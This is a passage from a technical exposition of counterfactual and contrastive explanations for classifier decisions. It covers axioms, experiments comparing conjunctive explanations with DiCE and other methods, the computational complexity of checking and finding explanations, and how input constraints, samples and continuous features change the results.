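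A support turns a closest-world conditional into a strict one by adding the facts that the conditional relies on. This resembles Nelson Goodman's 1947 view that a counterfactual is true when its antecedent and some further premises together entail its consequent. Goodman could not say which facts may serve as premises without using counterfactuals, since some facts would no longer hold if the antecedent were true. This problem doesn't arise in Amgoud and Cooper's setting, where every combination of feature values is an instance, so any value that x has can stay the same while other features change.

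For classifiers with yes/no features, Liu and Lorini prove that reversing all the values in a contrastive explanation would have changed the class. But a set of values whose reversal would have changed the class isn't always a contrastive explanation, because it may include unnecessary changes. For example, if a classifier returns 0 only when p and q are both true, reversing both changes the class, but reversing either one would have been enough.

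Ignatiev and colleagues build on this work to define a *closest-world explanation*, which joins with "or" all the instances of another class that differ from x on the fewest features. For (1, 0, 0), these instances are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so the explanation is "if f2 or f3 had been 1". This is equivalent to joining all the outputs of the explainer that prefers the fewest literals.

The closest-world explanation includes all the nearest alternatives, but it guarantees the new decision only for those instances. For example, "f2 or f3 is 1" is also true of (0, 1, 0), which is in class 0. A conjunctive explanation gives only one alternative but can guarantee the new decision throughout a region around it. Alice might want the first kind to choose between options, and the second to make sure her chosen option still works if other parts of her application change.

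People usually infer from "if A or B, then C" that A would lead to C and that B would too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* points out that this inference can fail. Suppose Spain would have joined the Axis if it had joined either the Allies or the Axis in the Second World War. It does not follow that Spain would have been on the Axis side if it had joined the Allies. The inference is safe for closest-world explanations because all the alternatives are equally close to x. This assumes, with Lewis, that worlds can tie for closest; Stalnaker did not allow ties, so on his account only one of the alternatives could count as closest.

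Lewis and Stalnaker also disagreed about whether a closest world always exists. Lewis gave the example of imagining a one-inch line to be longer. Any increase could have been smaller, so no longer length is the closest to one inch. Similarly, if a bank approves every income above 30K but not 30K itself, and incomes can take any real value, no approved income is the closest to 20K. Measuring distance by the number of changed features avoids this problem, because every new income counts as one change. But infinitely many incomes are then tied for closest, and the explanation would have to include them all. Conjunctive explanations avoid both problems because they need only one witness and no measure of distance.

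### How the two kinds compare in practice

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm and the existing methods on the same 3,755 cases, for both tree ensembles and small neural networks. The 21 datasets have 7 to 60 features. The table gives means, with medians in brackets where available.

| Conjunctive explanations | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 2.10 (0.50) | 0.31 (0.08) |
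| Features to change | 1.97 (1) | 2.06 (1) |
| Features in the support | 8.24 (7) | 20.58 (17) |
| Share of features left free | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| Explanations that cover only the witness | 0.2% | 21.8% |

The algorithm finished on every prediction. The search for closest-world explanations ran only on the tree ensembles, whose thresholds divide each continuous feature into finitely many intervals. It reached the five-minute limit in 428 of the 3,755 cases. When it finished, the median explanation listed 19 alternatives and the longest listed 17,697. The median time was 2.17 seconds, but slow searches raised the mean to at least 51.9 seconds.

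A conjunctive explanation changes the same features as the contrastive explanation it starts from, so the small number of changes is not a result of the support. The experiment shows how many other features people would have to keep the same. For the tree ensembles, a typical explanation changes one feature and keeps about seven others. For the networks, it keeps about seventeen, and more than a fifth of the explanations guarantee the new decision only for the witness.

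Some of the networks' supports were long because the witnesses were poor. About 35% of the original witnesses were almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. Choosing better witnesses took an average of four milliseconds, raised the share of free features to 22.2%, and reduced the share of explanations that cover only the witness to 11.8%. On one dataset, though, that share was still 66%.

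The figure for tree ensembles is inflated because some models ignore many of their features, and an ignored feature is always free. On one dataset with 58 features, the model used only one. The explanations left the other 57 (98.3%) free, but not that one. Among the features that the models used, the average share left free was 48.9%.

The guarantee is also narrow for continuous features in the networks, because it holds only when each changed feature has exactly the witness's value and each supporting feature keeps its old one. If the explanation changes income to 35K, the guarantee doesn't cover 36K, even if the bank would obviously approve it. In a tree ensemble, all values between two adjacent thresholds have the same effect, so the guarantee covers the whole interval.

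### Comparison with methods that return one point

DiCE, Growing Spheres and the method of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell each return a single altered input, with no guarantee that any other input would get the new decision. The table omits cases where the altered input did not change the class. The last column shows how often the conjunctive explanation changed no more features than the altered input did.

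| Model | Method | Features changed, mean (median) | Conjunctive changed no more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensembles | DiCE | 2.31 (2) | 87.2% |
| Tree ensembles | Growing Spheres | 3.51 (3) | 95.3% |
| Tree ensembles | Wachter et al. | 20.59 (16) | 100% |
| Neural networks | DiCE | 2.08 (2) | 79.9% |
| Neural networks | Growing Spheres | 9.84 (9) | 97.2% |
| Neural networks | Wachter et al. | 20.12 (15) | 99.7% |

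Ignatiev and colleagues warn against reading these results as a general ranking. The method of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell minimises the total size of the changes, so it may make many small changes rather than one large one. DiCE was also faster than the conjunctive method on the tree ensembles, averaging 0.48 seconds compared with 2.10.

DiCE also sometimes needed fewer changes. On one dataset, its explanations of the network changed 4.2 features on average, compared with 6.1 for the conjunctive ones. This can happen because the algorithm's set of changes is minimal only in that no part of it would be enough, so a different set could be smaller. The networks were also tiny, with at most 1,121 trainable parameters, so the running times are weak evidence of how fast the algorithm would run on large models.

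Computing an abductive explanation for the altered input also adds a guarantee to the output of any of these methods. With DiCE, this left 57.3% of features free for the tree ensembles, compared with 58.3% for the conjunctive method, and 22.1% compared with 22.2% for the networks with improved witnesses. Starting from a contrastive explanation therefore does not make the guaranteed region much larger.

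The advantage is that the abductive explanation then includes every suggested change. With DiCE, the explanation left out at least one change in 22.6% of cases for the tree ensembles and 9.2% for the networks. With the method of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, the figures were 99.2% and 82.6%. Ignatiev and colleagues regard such omissions as a practical weakness, since people following the suggestions would change something that the guarantee doesn't depend on.

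But the omissions are also easy to fix. If the abductive explanation leaves out a feature that DiCE suggested changing, that feature can keep its old value and the new decision will still follow. Dropping all such changes gives a shorter credulous reason, with the unchanged features in the abductive explanation as its support. The remaining changes may still not be minimal, but they come with the same kind of guarantee. A developer who already uses DiCE could keep it and add only the second half of the algorithm, if a solver can handle the model.

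## How hard is it to check or find each kind of explanation?

The outing classifier has nine instances, so a reader can answer any question about it by reading the table. A loan form with 60 yes/no questions has more than a billion billion possible applications, which is too many to list. Whether an explainer is usable on such a form depends on how many applications it has to check.

Amgoud and Cooper study two problems for each explainer L. The *checking* problem is to decide whether a given partial assignment E is in L(Q) for a given query Q. The *finding* problem is to return some member of L(Q), given only Q, or report that there is none. Amgoud and Cooper assume that the classifier is a known Boolean formula, which combines yes/no features with "and", "or" and "not".

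### NP-hard, co-NP-complete and SAT oracles

Theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of its input. Trying all 2ⁿ combinations of n yes/no features is not efficient in this sense.

The standard hard problem is *satisfiability*, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a given formula true. Anyone given such values can confirm that they work by evaluating the formula once. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that one can verify efficiently. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

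For problems in co-NP, the "no" answers have such proofs. An example is the *tautology* problem, which is to decide whether a formula is true for every choice of values. One choice that makes the formula false proves that it isn't a tautology, but there is no obvious short proof that it is one. A problem is *co-NP-complete* if it is in co-NP and at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP.

A *SAT oracle* is an imaginary device that solves SAT in one step and gives satisfying values if any exist. Real SAT solvers are often quick, though not on every formula, so the number of oracle calls is a rough guide to an explainer's work in practice.

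### Results for the five types

The table gives the results of Theorems 13 and 14 for n yes/no features, with corrections to the last three rows. "Easy" means one evaluation of the classifier is enough, plus a comparison of E and x where needed. Amgoud and Cooper say this takes time proportional to n, which leaves out the time to evaluate a long formula.

| Explainer | Checking an explanation | Finding one | Oracle calls to find one |
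|---|---|---|---|
| gNec | co-NP-complete | NP-hard | at most n |
| sNec | easy | NP-hard | 1 |
| gSuf | co-NP-complete | NP-hard | 1 |
| sSuf | co-NP-complete | easy | none |
| cSuf | easy | NP-hard | 1 |
| Fewest features by inclusion | co-NP-complete | NP-hard | about n |
| Fewest literals | co-NP-complete | NP-hard | about log₂ n |
| Smallest distance | depends on the distance | NP-hard | depends on the distance |

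Checking an explanation is easy when it only requires classifying one input. For a credulous sufficient reason, that input is x↓E. For a sceptical necessary reason, it is x with the values in E flipped, because each yes/no value has only one replacement. Explanations of the other three types are claims about many inputs. For example, a high income rules out refusal on the 60-question form only if none of the 2⁵⁹ applications with a high income is refused. A single refused application would disprove the claim, so the problem is in co-NP.

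One instance y of another class is enough to give a reason of type cSuf, gSuf or sNec, which is y \ x, y itself or x \ y respectively. One oracle call finds y, but without an oracle the search is NP-hard, because the other class may contain a single instance among 2ⁿ. Success guarantees that cSuf and gSuf explanations exist, but it doesn't help find them.

But a bank usually has an approved application on file, which it can use as y without any search. So the hardness of finding these three types matters mainly when no example of another class is available.

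Global necessary reasons need a different search, since the class may have no core literal. For each literal of x, an oracle call checks whether any instance of the same class lacks it. If none does, the literal is core and is a reason by itself.

### A reduction from the tautology problem

Amgoud and Cooper prove that checking is hard by translating the tautology problem into the checking problem. Such a translation is called a *reduction*. Let Ψ be a formula over some yes/no features, and add one more feature, s. The classifier returns 1 if s is yes and Ψ is true, and 0 otherwise. Let x be the instance with every feature set to no, which is in class 0.

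The set {(s, yes)} shares no literal with x, so it is a sceptical sufficient reason against class 0 exactly when every instance with s = yes is in class 1. For these instances, the classifier returns 1 exactly when Ψ is true. So {(s, yes)} is such a reason exactly when Ψ is a tautology.

For example, let Ψ be "(p and q) or not p". The formula is false when p is yes and q is no, so the instance with p = yes, q = no and s = yes is in class 0, and {(s, yes)} is not a reason. Adding "or not q" to Ψ makes it a tautology, and {(s, yes)} becomes a reason.

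Writing down the new classifier takes little longer than copying Ψ. An efficient way to check sceptical sufficient reasons would therefore give an efficient test for tautologies. The same classifier can be used to prove the result for gSuf, because the condition on the instances with s = yes is the same. It also works for gNec with the set {(s, no)}, since the instances that lack this literal are again those with s = yes.

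If Ψ is never true, the construction gives class 0 to everything, which the definition of a classifier does not allow. Amgoud and Cooper take Ψ to be a list of "and" clauses joined by "or", which makes this case easy to detect in advance, because such a formula is never true only if every clause contradicts itself.

The reductions for finding explanations have a similar but less obvious gap. For cSuf, the classifier again combines a formula with s, and any credulous reason against class 0 gives values that satisfy the formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, there is no valid query. The result still holds, because one could run a supposedly efficient explainer until its time limit and test whether its output satisfies the formula, which would solve SAT in either case.

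### What changes with a third value

With yes/no features, finding a sceptical sufficient reason only requires testing the instance with every value flipped. But if that flipped instance is a reason, following it means changing every answer on the applicant's form. An explainer can shorten it by removing literals one at a time, using an oracle call to check that the remaining ones still rule out the class. The tautology reduction shows that this extra work is hard to avoid. If Ψ is a tautology, {(s, yes)} is the only sceptical sufficient reason without superfluous literals, so an explainer that always returned such a reason could be used to test for tautologies.

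Now suppose that each of the n features can be 0, 1 or 2, and that x has the value 2 everywhere and is in class 0. There are 2ⁿ instances that share no value with x. Let the classifier put such an instance in class 1 exactly when it satisfies a formula Φ, and put every instance with some 2s but not all 2s in class 1. Two problems that were easy become hard on this classifier:

- A sceptical sufficient reason exists exactly when *some* of the 2ⁿ instances are in class 1, so finding one means solving SAT.
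- The whole of x is a sceptical necessary reason exactly when *all* of them are in class 1, so checking it means testing whether Φ is a tautology.

When each feature has two values, there is only one instance to check in either case. Credulous reasons stay easy to check however many values the features have, because E specifies the replacements.

Amgoud and Cooper do not cover finding a sceptical necessary reason when features have more than two values. This problem is probably harder than any in the table. Suppose some features are yes/no and currently no, while others can be yes, no or blank and are currently blank. The classifier returns 1 if no feature is blank and a formula Φ is true. A sceptical necessary reason against the current class 0 must then include every blank, and its other literals determine the values of the yes/no features. Such a set of literals is a reason exactly when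 Φ is true for those values, whatever values replace the blanks.

Deciding whether such a choice exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains both NP and co-NP. Theorists expect that such problems can't be solved with a polynomial number of SAT calls, so the bound of n calls in Theorem 14 probably doesn't extend to sNec when features can take more than two values.

### Checking that an explanation is minimal

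Amgoud and Cooper state that checking is also easy for the explainer that minimises the set of changed features by inclusion. The test in their proof is only whether E changes the class. For x3, the freezing day with a reader, {hot, skiing} passes this test, but the explainer does not return it because {hot} alone changes the class.

Removing one literal at a time from E would not be a sufficient test either. On the odd-or-even classifier with three features, flipping all three values passes that test, although flipping one would be enough to change the class.

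The paper's reduction for the fewest-literals explainer shows that checking inclusion-minimality is co-NP-complete. The reduction takes a formula Φ and adds an extra feature s. The classifier returns 1 if s is 1 and Φ is true, or if every feature is 1. The instance x has the value 0 everywhere, and the explanation E changes every value to 1. E changes the class, so checking whether it is inclusion-minimal means checking whether fewer changes would also change the class.

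Suppose Φ is false when all its features are 1. Any other instance in class 1 then satisfies Φ and changes fewer features than E. So E has the fewest literals exactly when Φ is unsatisfiable. Since E changes every feature, any smaller set of changed features is a proper subset of E's, so E is also inclusion-minimal exactly when Φ is unsatisfiable.

Amgoud and Cooper leave out the assumption about Φ. Without it, the reduction fails when the only input that satisfies Φ sets every feature to 1, because Φ is satisfiable but nothing is better than E. The hardness result still holds, because one can evaluate Φ on that input first.

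The result for distance-based explainers does not hold for every distance. The same proof applies if the distance is the number of changed features. But if the distance treats all other instances as equally far from x, every credulous reason is a closest one, and checking is easy again.

Finding an inclusion-minimal explanation also takes more work than the method in the published proof, which picks any instance y of another class and returns y \ x, a set that may not be inclusion-minimal. The theorem's bound of n calls is still about right. In the first half of their algorithm for conjunctive explanations, Ignatiev and colleagues start with a set of features to change and remove features from it one at a time, using one call for each.

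Theorem 14 gives no bound for the fewest-literals explainer, but binary search can find its explanations. Each oracle call checks whether at most k changes can alter the class, and each answer halves the range of possible k. For 60 yes/no features, this takes about six calls. The resulting explanation is also inclusion-minimal. With a real solver, limiting the number of changes can make each call slower.

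### When deleting features fails

Deletion relies on monotonicity, which means that allowing more features to change never rules out a change of class. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) identify this property as the reason greedy deletion finds minimal explanations. They also show that explanations of individual inputs lack this property when random new values must change the class with at least a given probability.

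In the outing table, for example, the decision for x5, the freezing day with a climber, is the cinema. Drawing a new temperature at random from all three values changes the decision with probability 2/3. Drawing a new activity at random as well lowers that probability to 5/9. With a threshold of 0.6, the temperature alone qualifies, but the two features together do not. An algorithm that starts with both features and deletes from there would therefore fail at the start.

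Bassan and colleagues prove that finding minimal explanations of this probabilistic kind is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even when the probabilities come from a finite dataset. Yet finding the global versions takes polynomial time for any model that one can evaluate efficiently. This is compatible with Theorem 13, where the global types are among the hard ones to check, because the two results use "global" differently. Bassan and colleagues average over the dataset, which one can do by going through the data, while Amgoud and Cooper's global reasons have to hold for every possible input.

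### Models that are easier to explain

The hardness results concern arbitrary formulas, and many of the problems become tractable for more restricted models. In a decision tree, each input follows one path to a leaf that gives its class. A tree cannot have more leaves than its size, so an algorithm can examine them all. To check a global sufficient reason E, it looks for a leaf of x's class that some input containing E can reach. To find an explanation with the fewest literals, it counts how many features of x would have to change to reach each leaf of another class.

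Sceptical necessary reasons are an exception when features can have many values. Suppose a bank's decision tree first tests which office received the application. Alice's office refuses everyone. Each other office has a short list of answers to yes/no questions and approves anyone who gives at least one of them.

A sceptical necessary reason for Alice's refusal has to include the branch. It doesn't specify which branch would replace hers, so her other changes must include at least one answer from every other branch's list. Choosing yes/no answers that meet this condition is a version of SAT. Finding a sceptical necessary reason is therefore NP-hard even for decision trees, although checking one is easy.

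Monotonic models are another favourable case. Each feature's values run from worse to better, and a better value never turns an approval into a refusal. One can check whether E rules out refusal by giving every other feature its worst value and evaluating the model once. To find an inclusion-minimal explanation of Alice's refusal, one starts with the best value for every feature and restores Alice's values one at a time, keeping each restored value if the application is still approved.

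This doesn't give the fewest literals. If a bank requires at least one qualification from each of several overlapping lists, finding the smallest set of qualifications that meets the requirement is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects results for many kinds of model. Finding a counterfactual takes polynomial time for decision trees and for perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Finding an inclusion-minimal counterfactual also takes polynomial time for monotonic models. Finding a counterfactual is NP-complete for neural networks with ReLU units and for voting ensembles of perceptrons.

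A model can also be readable without being easy to explain. A decision set is a list of if-then rules with a default class. This makes it a formula of "and" clauses joined by "or", so the tautology reduction applies to it directly. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) likewise find that some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets than for decision trees. Their "global contrastive explanations" are the same as global sufficient reasons.

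An explanation is easier to find if a short one exists. On a form with 60 yes/no questions, there are only 36,050 ways to change one, two or three answers, and a program can try them all without a solver. But the number of combinations grows quickly as more changes are allowed. For decision sets, Ordyniak and colleagues prove a hardness result that suggests no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general.

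Finding even an approximately optimal counterfactual is hard. Artelt and colleagues study the objective of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, which is the sum of a penalty for missing the requested output and λ times the distance. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sum within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum. The result covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes/no inputs.

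Even such a loose guarantee is hard to achieve, partly because of λ. When λ is tiny, an input that reaches the requested output has a total close to zero. Any solution within the allowed factor must then reach that output too, so an algorithm with this guarantee would have to solve the hard part of the search. Artelt and colleagues suggest that developers aim for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one, and call for research on average cases. Their advice depends on such research, because finding any counterfactual is hard in the worst case.

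## What happens when some inputs are impossible or only a sample is known?

Amgoud and Cooper assume that each feature has finitely many values, that every combination of values is an input, and that the class of every input is available. Real applications often break these assumptions. An income can be any amount, no 16-year-old loan applicant has 20 years of work experience, and an outside auditor may see only some of a bank's past decisions.

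### Removing one outing

Suppose nobody can ski on a mild day because there is no snow, so x9 (mild, skiing) is impossible. The other eight outings keep their classes, and "every instance" in the definitions now means "every possible instance". The table shows what this changes for x3, the freezing day with a reader.

| Explainer | New reasons for x3 |
|---|---|
| gNec | none |
| sNec | {freezing, reading} |
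| gSuf | {skiing}, {mild, skiing} |
| sSuf | {skiing}, {mild, skiing} |
| cSuf | none |

{skiing} was already a credulous reason for x3, and it failed to be a sceptical one only because skiers went to the cinema on mild days. Since that combination can't occur, skiers now never go to the cinema, and {skiing} is a sceptical sufficient reason too. The whole of x3 becomes a sceptical necessary reason, where x3 had none before, because the possible instances that differ from it in both features (x1, x2 and x7) lead to the beach or the mountain.

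In general, ruling out inputs can only add reasons of the first four types, because each is a claim about all inputs of some kind, and fewer inputs remain as possible counterexamples. It can only remove credulous reasons, because each must lead to a remaining instance. For x2, the mild day with a climber, {skiing} is no longer a credulous reason because it leads to x9, which is ruled out.

### Explanations that nothing can contradict

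The new reason {mild, skiing} is worthless, since it satisfies Strong Validity for x3 only because no possible instance contains it. Requiring every explanation to be part of at least one possible instance would exclude such cases.

This requirement isn't enough when the rest of the input stays fixed. For x8, the mild day with a reader, {skiing} satisfies Novelty and Strong Validity, and it is part of two possible instances, x4 and x7. But writing it into x8 gives x9, which is impossible. {skiing} is therefore a sceptical sufficient reason for x8 but not a credulous one. So two of Amgoud and Cooper's results no longer hold, namely that Strong Validity implies Weak Validity and that every sceptical sufficient reason is credulous. Both proofs assume that x↓E is always an instance.

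Weak Validity should therefore require x↓E to be possible and to have a different class. The theorem characterising the cSuf family then still holds, with the same proof. The explainer cSuf also still answers every query, provided the possible instances fall into at least two classes.

Necessary reasons have a similar problem. Suppose a form records that an applicant is a husband and is married. Changing only the marital status would give an unmarried husband, so x⊖{(status, married)} contains no possible instance, and {(status, married)} vacuously satisfies Sceptical Validity whatever the model predicts. Feasibility prevents this when there are no constraints, but with constraints one must also require that x⊖E contains a possible instance.

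Recoding temperature as three yes/no features causes the same problem, since changing "freezing" alone gives an impossible day. A sceptical necessary reason that avoids this problem could be {(freezing, yes), (hot, no)}, but changing both values just makes the day hot.

### How existing work handles constraints

Most research on constraints concerns explanations of why a decision came out as it did. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the reason "the patient took A and not B" shortens to "the patient took A". Constraints never make the shortest reason longer, but they can increase the number of reasons. For one finished game of noughts and crosses, Gorji and Rubin found 8 reasons without constraints, 11 when no square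 could hold both symbols, and 46 when the players also had to take turns.

We can still use algorithms that ignore constraints when some inputs are impossible. We first give every impossible input the class of x, then use the algorithm to look for feature values that guarantee this class.

For counterfactuals, the class assigned to impossible inputs should depend on the axiom. For Strong Validity, they need a different class from x, so that they never count against an explanation. For Weak Validity, they need the same class as x, so that reaching one never counts as changing the decision. In effect, the two axioms apply to different classifiers, which is why Strong Validity no longer implies Weak Validity.

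*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) includes a Consistency axiom, which requires an explanation to satisfy all the constraints. The paper's explanations are always part of a possible input, so they satisfy the axiom automatically, but explanations that name new values may violate it. For these, it is safer to require that some possible input contains the explanation, because a set of values can violate no constraint by itself and still not be part of any possible input. For example, if one constraint excludes self-employed applicants with payslips and another excludes those without, {self-employed} violates neither constraint, but no possible input contains it.

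Cooper and Amgoud also show that constraints can create superfluous reasons. Suppose a bank's model uses only income and approves everyone in the 35K band, and only people in that band can have company cars. Everyone with a company car is then approved, although the model doesn't use that feature. "If you had had a company car" would be a global sufficient reason for Alice, who earns 20K, but it would be useless advice. The corrected Weak Validity excludes it because a company car with an income of 20K is impossible.

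A decision can also have very many superfluous reasons. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a model uses a single yes/no feature, which is yes exactly when enough of the other features are. With eleven features, one decision has 252 superfluous reasons and one reason that names the feature the model uses. To remove superfluous reasons, they compare *coverage*, the set of possible instances that contain an explanation, and drop any explanation whose coverage is strictly inside another's. For counterfactuals, this would drop the company car and any explanation that no possible instance contains, as long as another explanation has non-empty coverage. But checking that an explanation passes this test is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that contains both NP and co-NP.

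Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that constraints can shorten abductive explanations but lengthen contrastive ones. An abductive explanation that holds without constraints still holds with them, though some of its features may become unnecessary. Every contrastive explanation under constraints contains one that was sufficient without them, so it may require changing more features. For one type of model on census data, adding constraints reduced the average size of the smallest abductive explanation from 7.46 features to 3.65 and increased that of the smallest contrastive explanation from 1.00 to 1.60.

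In one example, changing a separated man's marital status to "married" would change a prediction about his income. He is also recorded as "not in family", and one rule requires every man recorded that way to be separated, so his relationship has to change too. The rule fits the six rows of data in the example but is false in general, because a man who lives outside a family may never have married.

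Learning rules from data is risky because the rules can exclude many real cases. Yu and colleagues extracted about 2,000 rules per dataset, and on average each was correct for about 99% of new rows. But if 2,000 rules each fail for 1% of new inputs, a new input breaks 20 of them on average. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) distinguishes hard constraints specified by users from soft ones inferred from data.

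Existing counterfactual methods often ignore constraints. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) found that 55.9% to 100% of the counterfactuals from DiCE broke the constraints on four datasets. In one example, DiCE enlarges a one-bedroom, one-bathroom Manhattan flat from 679 to 1,750 square feet. The data include a two-bedroom, two-bathroom flat of only 1,400 square feet, so the counterfactual breaks the rule that a property with more bedrooms and bathrooms than another of the same type must be at least as large.

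Their method moves each suggestion to the nearest input that satisfies the constraints, then checks the class again, because the move may have restored the original decision. All its final counterfactuals satisfied the constraints, and on most datasets they were less than 10% further from the original input. Finding the nearest such input is NP-hard, and a direct approach took over 18,000 seconds to find one counterfactual on one dataset. Asael and colleagues' optimisations made this step up to 63 times faster.

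### When only a sample is known

A large one-bedroom flat is unusual but not impossible, so the rule about flats describes the data more than it describes which flats can exist. Explainers that use only a sample always have this problem because, as Cooper and Amgoud point out, they treat the sampled inputs as the only possible ones.

Suppose all nine outings are possible again, but the explainer knows only these five:

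| Instance | Temperature | Activity | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | hot | climbing | beach |
| x2 | mild | climbing | mountain |
| x3 | freezing | reading | cinema |
| x4 | freezing | skiing | mountain |
| x7 | hot | skiing | beach |

The only cinema day in the sample is x3, so guarantees about the cinema are easy to meet:

| Claim about x3 | In the sample | For all nine outings |
|---|---|---|
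| {freezing} is a global necessary reason | true | false (x8, x9) |
| {reading} is a global necessary reason | true | false (x5, x9) |
| {mild} is a sceptical sufficient reason | true | false (x8, x9) |
| {climbing} is a sceptical sufficient reason | true | false (x5) |
| {hot} is a sceptical sufficient reason | true | true |
| {skiing} is a credulous sufficient reason | true | true |

Anyone who followed {mild} would still end up at the cinema. The sample-based reasons also contradict each other. On a mild day with a reader, {mild} rules out the cinema and {reading} rules out the beach and the mountain, so no class is left.

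Credulous reasons don't have this problem. Each comes from a sampled instance with a different class, so it is true of the classifier, provided that the sample records the classifier's decisions and not the real outcomes. Some credulous reasons may still be missing, as {hot} is here because the sample lacks x6, the hot day with a reader. An explainer that can run the classifier on new inputs could still find {hot} by testing x6. A claim that an explanation is the *smallest* possible change is less reliable, because a smaller change may lead to an instance outside the sample.

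### Axioms for sample-based explainers

Amgoud and colleagues' 2024 axioms cover this setting, but they apply to reasons why an input has its class rather than to counterfactuals. One of them, coherence, prevents contradictions between reasons for different classes. In Cooper and Amgoud's example, if a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs, then a platypus, which does both, would have to be a mammal and not a mammal.

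Amgoud and colleagues also use Irreducibility, under which deleting any literal from a reason must let in a sampled instance of another class. Strong Irreducibility allows that instance to come from outside the sample. Counter-Monotonicity requires that a larger sample never adds reasons. The five minimal conflicts among sets that include Feasibility and Validity come from these combinations:

- Feasibility, Success, Coherence and Irreducibility
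- Feasibility, Coherence and Completeness
- Strong Irreducibility and Strong Completeness
- Feasibility, Validity, Success, Irreducibility and Monotonicity
- Feasibility, Validity, Success, Irreducibility and Counter-Monotonicity

Three sampled rows are enough to show that Success, Coherence and Irreducibility conflict. Suppose the rows are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), each with a different class. The only reason without superfluous literals for the class of (0, 1) is that the second feature is 1, and the only one for the class of (1, 0) is that the first feature is 1. The unsampled input (1, 1) satisfies both reasons, which violates Coherence because they are reasons for different classes.

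Amgoud and colleagues conclude that explainers should give up Irreducibility. They characterise the explainers that satisfy Feasibility, Success and Coherence by *envelopes*. An envelope is a set of reasons that are valid in the sample, never contradict each other, and cover every sampled instance. According to their theorem, such an explainer returns every member of its envelope that is part of x. This is slightly too strong, because when two instances of the same class share a reason, an explainer can return that reason for one and only the complete instance for the other without violating any of the three axioms. The theorem should allow the explainer to return any non-empty selection of the envelope members that are part of x.

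Avoiding contradictions can make reasons long. In a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features, "gives milk" is enough to identify the antelope as a mammal within the sample, but a reason that conflicts with no other sample-based reason needed 14 features. One can instead fit a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on every sampled animal and explain the tree. This gave "gives milk" for the antelope and "has feathers and gives no milk" for the crow. These reasons can't contradict each other because the tree assigns each input one class, but they may not hold for the original classifier.

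Amgoud and colleagues leave sample-based contrastive explanations to future work, but several of their results also apply to counterfactuals. Checking a reason of any of the five types against a sample takes one pass through the rows, even if the classifier is a black box. Explaining a decision tree that fits the sample would also remove contradictions between sufficient reasons, with the same risk that the tree is wrong outside the sample.

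The effect of Monotonicity carries over too. Together with Strong Validity within the sample, it requires explanations to hold for all inputs. An explainer that knows the classifier only on the sample can then return E only if the sample contains every input with E. The only explanations against the cinema that the five-row sample allows are the complete instances x1, x2, x4 and x7. Credulous reasons taken from the sample satisfy Monotonicity without this restriction, since adding a row doesn't remove any existing ones.

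### Continuous features

If an income can be any amount, a literal such as (income, 20K) fixes it exactly, which affects the five types differently.

**Global necessary reasons** almost never include a continuous feature, because every member of the class would need exactly the same value.

**Sceptical necessary reasons** become nearly as rare. Alice's income would be one only if the bank approved every other income, including £20,000.01. More generally, if small changes to her continuous features never alter the decision, no sceptical necessary reason consists only of those features.

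Global and sceptical sufficient reasons can still exist, but each covers only exact values. Novelty is also much weaker, because an explainer can satisfy it by changing a value by a tiny amount instead of keeping it. For example, £20,000.01 counts as a new value.

Credulous sufficient reasons still exist for every query, and checking one takes a single evaluation. But only one direction of the ranking theorem still holds. Every explainer that satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity returns the top of some faithful ranking, but a faithful ranking over infinitely many explanations may have no top. For example, a ranking by distance has no top if no approved income is the closest to Alice's.

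Dividing each continuous feature into intervals, as the thresholds of a tree ensemble do, makes the set of possible inputs finite again. Yu and colleagues divided numeric features into four to six intervals before training their models. A neural network trained on exact values may assign different classes to inputs that fall in the same combination of intervals.

Another approach is to limit the guarantee to nearby inputs. In *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024), a set of features explains a decision if keeping their values guarantees the same decision for every input within a distance ε of the original. Applying this limit directly to Strong Validity would bring back vacuous explanations. If ε allows income to change by at most 10K, no input within ε of Alice's application has an income of 35K, so no input could contradict {(income, 35K)}. Measuring the distance from the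 altered input x↓E avoids this, because the guarantee then always covers at least that input.
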